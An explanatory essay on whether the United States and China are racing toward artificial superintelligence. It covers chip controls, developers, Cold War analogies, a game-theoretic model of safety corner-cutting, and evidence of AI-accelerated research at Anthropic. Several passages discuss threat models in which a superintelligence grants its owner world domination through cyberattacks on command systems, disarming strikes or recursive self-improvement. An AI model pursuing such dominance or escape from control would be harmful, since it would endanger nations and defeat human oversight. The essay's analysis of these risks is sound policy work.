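# Are the United States and China Racing to Build Artificial Superintelligence?

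## What is being claimed, and the terms needed

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. American politicians, executives and analysts often describe the two countries as racing each other to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built ASI. People disagree about whether there is a race to build it, and the answer bears on whether the United States should keep restricting the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy.

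The view most familiar in Washington is that both countries are racing. Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race" in a clip from *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a recorded discussion at the Brookings think tank. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, breaks this view into three claims: the two countries are in a decisive race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at the level of a competent human; whoever finishes first wins a permanent strategic advantage; and the only rational policy is therefore to go as fast as possible while denying chips and technology to Beijing. Graylin accepts that the competition is real but doubts much of the rest.

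Others think only one side is racing. The Wire China takes this position in the headline of *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), which adds that American companies are. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take a milder position in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and point out that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either.

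A further group rejects the idea of a race altogether. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a race needs a finish line and AI competition has none, since capabilities keep accumulating and rivals copy them quickly. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries talked about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model caused a stir in January 2025. It argues that officials use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, and then cite both as proof of the race. This claim is about how talk of a race sustains itself, so it could be right even if some laboratory is trying very hard to build superintelligence.

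### Four claims inside one word

The word "race" bundles together four claims that need separate answers:

1. The United States is building ASI.
2. China is trying to build ASI.
3. Chinese developers cannot build models that compete with American ones.
4. Whoever gets to ASI first gains a lasting advantage.

The claims about building ASI concern what people want and what they do about it. The claim about Chinese developers concerns what they are able to do. The claim about a lasting advantage is a forecast, and it could be true even if nobody were trying to build ASI.

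A company can announce that it wants superintelligence while doing ordinary product work, or do work that leads to superintelligence without ever using the word. One reader of the LessWrong post *The AGI race between the US and China doesn't exist* objected that it took China's stated preferences at face value and ignored those revealed by its large output of AI research. Conduct is usually a better guide to aims than speeches, but it also leaves room for doubt. Froman observes in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that China puts less weight than the United States on the largest models and more on integrating AI into factories, "by choice or by necessity". Selling Chinese companies more chips might change little if they prefer factory applications, but it might change a lot if they have settled for them because they lack chips.

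The claim that Chinese developers cannot compete is hard to reconcile with the idea of a race, which requires rivals who can. People who want the United States to race rarely make the claim without qualification. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in the same Brookings discussion, describes China as second and "trailing substantially", but he also wants to make sure America keeps its lead, which suggests he worries the gap could shrink. "Cannot" is also ambiguous. It might mean that Chinese developers cannot match American models today, that they could not do so without American chips, or that they can only follow by training on the outputs of American models. "Competitive" is imprecise as well, since a model that trails the best one in the world may still be good enough, and cheap enough, to win customers from it.

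Anthropic, an American developer that favours tighter chip controls, treats the question as open and presents two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies hold a commanding lead because policymakers have tightened controls on computing power and disrupted Chinese efforts to copy American models. In the other, policymakers have failed to build on the lead or have loosened the controls, and China competes close to the frontier. In both, Anthropic assumes that Chinese developers could come close to the frontier if nobody stopped them.

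A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In the usual account, this lead comes from AI research automation, the use of AI models to do the research and engineering that produces better AI models. If each generation speeds up work on the next, the leader might pull away from a follower who started only a little behind. Rendall and colleagues report the belief that the first country to develop AGI could attain global dominance, but they also report doubts, including the possibility that spies would soon pass the advantage to another country.

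Froman wonders what could happen in six months that would put the first country to reach superintelligence in a categorically different position from the second. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" The questions are fair because "advantage" can mean anything from a good year of software exports to the ability to disarm a nuclear power, and people who say that being first matters do not always say which they mean.

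A person can consistently accept some of the four claims and reject others, and some people do. Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, considers the possibility that American laboratories will reach superintelligence. In his 2025 letter, he expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely, with no decisive advantage for whoever came first. He therefore entertains the claim about American ASI while rejecting the claims that Chinese developers cannot compete and that the winner keeps the prize.

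*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that the Chinese "don’t really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence" and are betting on robots, drones and practical uses. It adds that if American models crossed that threshold while Chinese ones were still approaching it, China's advantage in robots and drones would look much less impressive. On this view, China is not trying to build ASI, but being first might still matter a great deal. Someone who holds this view could favour restricting chips without believing that both countries are racing to build ASI.

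### AGI, ASI and the government's "Super Intelligence"

Artificial general intelligence is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that ASI might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

Writers draw the boundary between AGI and ASI in different places. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the American goal as systems that match or exceed human performance across most cognitive tasks, which is close to the definition above. Rendall and colleagues set the bar for AGI at the level of the *most* competent humans. Froman describes AGI as improving itself and surpassing human cognitive power, which is close to what others call ASI. Two people can therefore agree that American companies are racing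 to AGI but mean quite different systems. A few researchers maintain that AGI has already arrived, so someone who shares their view may think the race is over.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban ASI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill defines ASI to include any system that surpasses people in cognitive ability, or any system capable enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Because the second criterion is based on danger, it could cover a system that is superb at a few harmful things but mediocre at everything else, which most writers on the race would not call superintelligent.

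The term "superintelligence" has also been easier to misread since September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. SI covers whatever federal law already counted as AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the US Code's definition, a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, which includes spam filters. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

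The new vocabulary has also reached diplomacy. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced that both governments had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" and to hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". This shows that they agreed to talk about AI under Trump's name for it, but it doesn't prove that both are planning for ASI. In writing, spelling helps a little to tell the two meanings apart, because the industry usually writes *superintelligence* as one word, while the federal term is two capitalized words. That difference is lost in speech, so an official's spoken remark about "super intelligence" after September 2026 is weak evidence of anyone's interest in ASI unless the context makes the meaning clear.

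### Models, training and chips

Today's competition is over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The term is relative, so a model can fall well behind the frontier within a year without getting any worse. A country can also lead at the frontier for years without anyone there building ASI.

A model of this kind is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training is the process of setting these numbers. Computers run the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, measure how far its output falls from a target, and adjust the parameters slightly to bring the next output closer. In later stages, developers reward the model for answers that people prefer or solutions that a program verifies as correct.

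With an *open-weight* model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. The developer may still keep the training data and methods private, but cannot take the parameters back once people have copied them. With a closed model, the parameters stay on the developer's servers, and customers send questions to the model over the internet. These terms don't describe a model's quality or its developer's nationality.

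*Compute* is the computing power available for training, experiments and running models. Rendall and colleagues describe how, for at least a decade, developers have been able to turn more data and compute into steadily better performance. A developer's supply of advanced chips has therefore become a rough guide to its prospects. A company short of chips may have to choose between training its next model and serving the customers of its last one.

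Chip export controls are government rules that restrict sales abroad of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The United States applies such rules to China and has revised them several times. The American chip designer Nvidia made the H800, a processor with reduced specifications, so that it could still sell chips in China. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s.

### The developers, and the governments behind them

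Ten companies account for most of the argument.

| Developer | Country | Best-known models | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | AI company |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT, used in ChatGPT | AI company |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini | Google's AI laboratory, with headquarters in London |
| Meta | United States | Muse, and earlier Llama | Owner of Facebook and Instagram |
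| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek R1 and the V series | Offshoot of a hedge fund |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Online retail and cloud computing |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | AI start-up |
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu | China | GLM | Offshoot of Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax M series | AI start-up |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao | The company behind TikTok |

All ten are companies, not governments. Sentences that begin "the United States is" or "China is" tend to hide this. An American company can pursue ASI whether or not the president wants it to, and people in the American government disagree about AI. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, while Sanders and Casar want to make building ASI a crime.

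"China is trying to build ASI" has a similar range of meanings. The strongest is that the Communist Party's leadership has made ASI a national goal and is directing money and chips toward it. The weakest is that the founder of one company in Hangzhou has told an interviewer he would like to build it. Evidence for the weakest claim does not establish the strongest, and a party document about putting AI into factories does not show what that founder is working on.

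Companies also make claims about governments, and they have their own interests in doing so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes American technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper ads, industry papers and congressional hearings, to support policies ranging from export controls to lighter regulation. A company's statements to Congress about Beijing's intentions may be sincere, but they are direct evidence of what the company wants lawmakers to think and only indirect evidence of those intentions.

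## What would make it a race

A race in the strict sense meets four conditions: the rivals want the same thing, each adjusts its pace to what it believes the others are doing, there is a recognizable finish line, and the prize goes mainly to whoever reaches it first. People call many contests races when they meet only some of these conditions, usually without harm. The difference matters for superintelligence because the case for hurrying rests mostly on the finish line and the prize, while most of the evidence people offer for a race (spending, new models, anxious speeches) shows only a rivalry.

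Specialists don't define "race" strictly either. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND research institute and the University of Pennsylvania, lets each contributor use the word in their own way. It also cites an article that lists five separate races between the United States and China.

### Races and other contests

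Companies in the same market watch each other closely, but their competition has no finish line, and second place can be very profitable. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks there are two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The companies could compete at full speed even if neither government cared who won. A laboratory in San Francisco may bring forward a release because of another laboratory across town, but that is little evidence of a race with China.

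In an arms race, states build up their forces in response to each other. This can go on for decades without anyone finishing, and often the most a country gets from it is not falling behind. Scharre (2021) observes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that "AI arms race" has become a catchphrase among both supporters and critics of military AI. He quotes Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official who wanted more AI spending in 2018, as saying that there might be such a race but the United States wasn't yet in it. Armies can compete over drones and targeting software without anyone pursuing superintelligence.

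Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through their economies. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in new industries such as chemicals, but in Ding's view the United States pulled ahead because it spread machine tools and engineering skills more widely. Such a contest takes decades. The country that invents the technology may not win, and several countries can do well at once.

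Graylin applies a similar idea to AI. He distinguishes four kinds of race: a simple race to a benchmark, which has one winner; an arms race; an innovation race, which has many winners; and a platform race, in which the aim is to get others to build on your technology. He thinks the United States is putting its money into the first two while China increasingly competes in the other two. If he is right, the two countries do not share a goal, and "race" is the wrong word for what they are doing.

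Graylin's comparison with a stag hunt is less convincing. In that game, two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Graylin treats superintelligence as the stag, which the United States is chasing while China collects hares. But people who want the United States to race believe that one country can build superintelligence alone, so the comparison assumes the point in dispute.

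### The Moon race and the missile gap

The race to the Moon fits the definition well. In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. The Soviet leadership approved its own landing programme in 1964. Both sides wanted the same thing, each followed the other's launches, and everyone could recognise a landing. The prize was prestige, which went overwhelmingly to the country that got there first. The Moon race also shows that a government can be in a race and deny it. After the American landing in 1969, the Soviet Union gave up on its own and claimed that it had never been trying, and many people in the West believed this until evidence of the programme came out in the late 1980s.

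The "missile gap" of about 1960 is a messier case. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November a committee advising President Dwight Eisenhower warned that the Soviet Union could have a significant ICBM force by the end of 1959, which would expose American bombers to surprise attack. The warning was top secret, but somebody leaked parts of it to the press, according to former US intelligence official Greg Thielmann in RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021).

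Thielmann compares the forecasts with the facts in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. In late 1957 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 ICBMs by 1960, and the US Air Force expected 500. By early 1960 the CIA had cut its forecast for the end of that year to 36. The Soviet Union actually deployed two. The first American ICBM had become operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one. The United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

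Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won. The first task of his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, was to find out how large it was. McNamara recalls in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that within three or four weeks he and his deputy concluded that the gap was "exactly the reverse" of what people had thought. By his recollection, the United States had about 6,000 strategic nuclear warheads, most of them not on missiles, and the Soviet Union had about 300.

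Experts got this so wrong partly because they had too little information. A CIA history (1975) blames an "information gap of major proportions", which spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed only in late 1961. According to a declassified Department of Defense account, a working group looked for operational Soviet ICBM sites in early 1960 and found just one, the test range at Tyuratam. The official estimate at the time projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961.

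The analysts were also answering a misleading question. Thielmann explains that they projected how many missiles the Soviet Union *could* deploy, and politicians compared that figure with how many the United States *planned* to deploy. The Pentagon did not start to offer estimates of what the Soviet Union probably would do until January 1960. The high figures suited the Air Force, which wanted bigger budgets, and the Democrats, who wanted the presidency. They also suited the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages" and told his son that what mattered was that the Americans believed it.

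Still, the scare had some basis. A talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but that its cause was the impression Soviet rocketry had made on everyone from 1957 onward. The agency had a reputation to protect, but the Soviet rocket and the programme behind it were real. The *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (September 1961), which the State Department later published, cut the American figure for current Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, putting the number at about 50. The other analysts thought Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first rockets and to push ahead with a smaller model, and they expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963.

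The United States and the Soviet Union were in an arms race by the definition above, because both wanted ICBMs and the United States reacted to its rival. But nobody could have said how many missiles a country needed to finish the race. The closest thing to a finish line was the ability to destroy the other side's nuclear forces in one surprise attack. The Americans feared that the Soviet Union was close to having this ability and hurried to catch up, although the Soviet Union was actually behind.

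### Racing to the precipice

A race becomes more worrying if going faster means taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this situation. In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be extremely powerful.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses its level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

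A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is small, a team can beat a much more skilled one by dropping its precautions.

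Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Both choose the same safety level *s*. One of them now considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, which here is just *ε*. Winning is worth *s* to it on average and losing is worth nothing, so it gains *sε*.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has now made a disaster more likely by *ε*. That costs it *ε*/2.

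If *s* is 0.8, a team gains more than it loses by cutting its precautions, so it cuts them, and the other team does the same. They stop at *s* = 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the chance of disaster is 50%. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions, but its expected payoff is 0.25 instead of 0.5. For *n* teams that know nothing about capability, the equilibrium safety level is *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that fraction is above 1.

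Knowing about capabilities increases the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weaker teams choose less safety. With the numbers above, a team of capability *x* chooses safety *x*/2. The more capable team always wins, and the better of two random draws averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the risk rises to 67%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader limits its safety to its lead divided by *e* so that it stays ahead. The average lead is 1/3, which again gives a risk of 67%. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to this example and three variations.

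| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Same, with enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Same, with *μ* doubled to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Same, with five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity and a technology that rewards skill over recklessness both reduce the danger in every column. Adding teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

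None of this is evidence that the United States and China are racing, because the model assumes the shared goal, the finish line and the prize. It also assumes that skipping precautions makes development faster, and it leaves out everything that happens over time, including the chance to learn from a rival's accident. The model does show that reasonable teams who all dislike disasters can still run a large risk of one, and that the risk depends heavily on how much each team would mind a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing this enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

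The result about information is relevant to a disagreement between Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage. In her chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the murky period before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more open race might be steadier. Brundage replies in the same volume that speed is itself the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. The model supports Brundage on accidents, but it can't settle the disagreement because Kreps is worried about miscalculation between states, and no team in the model can attack another.

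### How big is the prize?

The model treats a team's loss from coming second as a parameter, *e*, but in the world that loss depends on what the winner could do with its lead. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, quotes Dan Wang, who traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. For Bostrom, the advantage had to be large enough for "complete world domination". Wang describes two ways of reaching it. A superintelligence might find cyberattacks that cripple an enemy's command of its own forces, or it might improve itself until its owner had a scientific lead that nobody could close.

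This kind of self-improvement would come from automating AI research, with each generation of models speeding up work on the next. If a model does good research, its developer can run thousands of copies at once. Rendall and colleagues add that the same loop might extend to designing and manufacturing AI chips. If each round is quicker than the one before, the result is an *intelligence explosion*.

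A short lead might then matter because faster research could turn it into a large technological gap. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster once it passes some threshold, and the leader passes it six months before the follower. In those six months, the leader does what would once have taken five years. The follower then gets the same boost and is still only six months behind on the calendar, but its rival's technology is five years ahead at the old pace of research. This is the best available answer to Froman's question about what could happen in six months. If AI makes research only twice as fast, the same lead amounts to one year of progress at the old pace, which gives the leader a good product but little more.

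Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also report the sceptics' reply that even very good ideas still have to go through procurement, production and use, and that an AI model can't speed up those steps just by thinking faster.

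#### Countermeasures

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon makes the most detailed case against the idea that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage. He argues that a country with nuclear weapons that can survive an attack is extremely dangerous to invade, however far ahead the invader is in other ways. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To dominate a nuclear power, a country with superintelligence would need to destroy all of that power's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

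Fearon thinks both very unlikely. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stockpiles at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender can add decoys, cut its control systems off from outside networks, and choose its moves by something like a coin toss, which no amount of intelligence can predict without the physical details. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a desperate country from smuggling a bomb in by sea. This kind of response has a Cold War precedent. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States had hesitated to build a heavy missile defence because the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it out, according to the Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967).

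Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They also repeat the suggestion that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it applies to every prediction about superintelligence, including the prediction that it would give its owner control of the world. Fearon's own concessions are better support for the other side. He allows that countermeasures take time, that a sudden lead in cyberattacks could greatly strengthen conventional forces in the short run, and that better targeting could help China in the opening stage of an attack on Taiwan.

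Fearon's argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that the first country to reach superintelligence could conquer a nuclear-armed rival. It gives much less reason to doubt that the rival could suffer lesser harms, such as losing a regional war or falling far behind economically, and a government could reasonably care a great deal about those.

#### Theft and imitation

A lead is worth less if others can steal or copy the technology. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the case for sacrificing regulation to speed assumes a durable lead, and he thinks software spreads too easily for a lead to last. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Graylin notes that a government can guard fissile material far more easily than code and know-how, and mentions reports that unauthorised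 people gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

This objection is weaker if AI progress speeds up, because a stolen model would quickly become outdated. If models improve slowly, a thief who takes last month's version has nearly everything. But if the leader's AI is doing five years of research in six months, that version is already ten months behind at the earlier pace of research, and the thief still needs enough chips to run many copies of it. Past rates of imitation come from a period when people did most of the research, so they are good evidence about ordinary competition but weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion. A thief who stole a model early enough might start an explosion of its own, though, and the leader's advantage would then depend largely on which side had more compute.

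#### Four years with the bomb

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. Graylin and Wang both take this as a sign that no such lead lasts. Soviet spies inside the American bomb project helped shorten the monopoly by stealing secrets.

Roggeveen points out, as neither of them does, that the value of a lead in building the atomic bomb depended on whether the countries were already fighting for survival. Being first mattered enormously during the Second World War, which would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb before the United States. It is less clear that coming second, third or even fourth made much difference in the Cold War. The United States did not use its four-year monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at the start, and most Americans did not want another war.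 A country that reached superintelligence first might or might not hold back in the same way, and its rivals would have to plan without knowing.

Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion can also use the example to argue the opposite. If research moved ten times faster, four years would produce as much progress as forty years at the old pace. The precedent shows that rivals catch up, but not that they do so before the leader can do anything important.

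### How a false belief starts a real race

A country reacts to what it believes about its rival, and that belief can be wrong. Suppose American officials wrongly think China is racing to build superintelligence, so they speed up their own work, loosen safety rules and restrict what China can buy. These measures would look much the same to Beijing whether the motive was fear or ambition. Chinese leaders might then conclude that the Americans know something about superintelligence that China has missed, or that letting Washington alone have it is too dangerous, and start a large programme of their own, which would make the American belief true. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, warn that it may feel compelled to do so if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

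The missile years show how the American half of this loop can work. In December 1962, well after he had learned that the missile gap favoured the United States, McNamara advised Kennedy to estimate the requirement for nuclear forces, then "double it and buy it". Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) reproduces the conversation. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman launchers in underground silos and 656 missile launchers on submarines. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech that year, McNamara (1967) defended planning for the "worst plausible case", but he also warned that each side's build-up necessarily triggered a reaction from the other, which he called the action-reaction phenomenon.

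The record doesn't support a simple claim that the American build-up caused the Soviet one. According to the 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred ICBMs and had settled on a better missile in about 1958, before most of the American expansion. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, dismissed the idea of action and reaction as a "portentous tautology". Harold Brown, a later defense secretary, complained that the Soviet Union built up both when the United States built up and when it slowed down. So if one country holds back, its rival may keep building anyway. And people who believe they are in a race can be wrong about their rival's present position but roughly right about its plans.

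A mistaken belief can do harm even if the rival never reacts. In the two-team example with *e* = 1, where the leader knows how far ahead it is, a leader with a lead of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If it instead underestimates its lead, as the United States did in the missile gap, and believes it is only 0.1 ahead, it cuts its safety level to 0.1. The chance of disaster rises to 90%, though the leader would have won either way. Armstrong and colleagues did not study mistaken beliefs, but this result follows directly from their rule for the leader.

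Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' expectations of AGI matter more for peace than its actual capabilities. A government that thinks its rival is about to win might even attack data centres, power supplies or researchers to prevent it, even if the feared advantage is imaginary. But Mueller says China's leaders might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, spy on them, and then try to put the technology to better use.

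## Is the United States building superintelligence?

To say that the United States is building ASI is to claim that American companies want to build it, that their current work leads towards it, and that they will succeed. There is good evidence that several companies want to build it, and since 2026 there has been fairly good evidence that their work leads towards it. The claim that they will succeed is a forecast, and forecasters' estimates differ by decades.

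### What the companies say they want

OpenAI is the most explicit about trying to build superintelligence. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was turning its aim beyond AGI, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word", and that June he called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company". Meta named a new division Meta Superintelligence Labs the same summer. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July that "developing superintelligence is now in sight". But the "personal superintelligence" he described is an assistant that knows its user well and helps with that user's goals, which it could do without being superintelligent.

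In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays under human control and works on problems people choose, such as medical diagnosis. A system that diagnoses disease far better than any doctor but is ordinary at everything else would not be ASI.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly use terms other than "superintelligence". In a 2024 essay, Amodei said he disliked the term AGI and preferred "powerful AI", which he described as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and working many times faster than a person. This is closer to ASI than what Meta and Microsoft call superintelligence. Google DeepMind talks mainly about AGI. In 2023, some of its researchers proposed a scale for measuring progress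 towards AGI and put ASI at the top, which suggests they see it as a later stage of the same work.

Talk of superintelligence helps a company attract engineers and investors, so speeches and blog posts are weak evidence on their own. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, is stronger evidence because investors can sue a company that misleads them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Few companies tell investors that their business depends on AI that improves itself, even though prospectuses routinely list everything that might go wrong. Anthropic's closest rivals are also American, so the filing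 is better evidence of a race between companies than of a race with China.

### How AI speeds up AI research

An improvement to a model usually goes through these steps:

1. A researcher thinks of a change, such as a different mix of training data.
2. Someone writes the code for a small trial.
3. The trial runs on AI chips, for hours or for weeks.
4. Researchers study the results and usually drop the idea.
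5. The few ideas that survive go into the next full-sized model.

AI models now write much of the code and help analyse the results. If each new model does these jobs better than the last, each round takes less time. The trials themselves are harder to shorten, because writing the code faster doesn't reduce the chips they need.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but this figure doesn't measure how much more research they did. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that the code is as good as before and no more verbose, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

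People can also be wrong about how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) says AI probably does speed developers up now, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the effect. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

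### Inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence of faster research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

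The main published evidence is a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. On Anthropic's version, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

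An index also has no natural unit. Calling progress "twice as fast" requires assuming that a ten-point gain represents as much improvement at the top of the scale as it does lower down, which nobody can check directly. The benchmarks have fewer and fewer questions that are hard for the newest models, which makes those models difficult to compare.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over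 the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. The public therefore has to rely largely on the judgement of METR, a careful and fairly independent group. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions.

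#### What a doubling implies about researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

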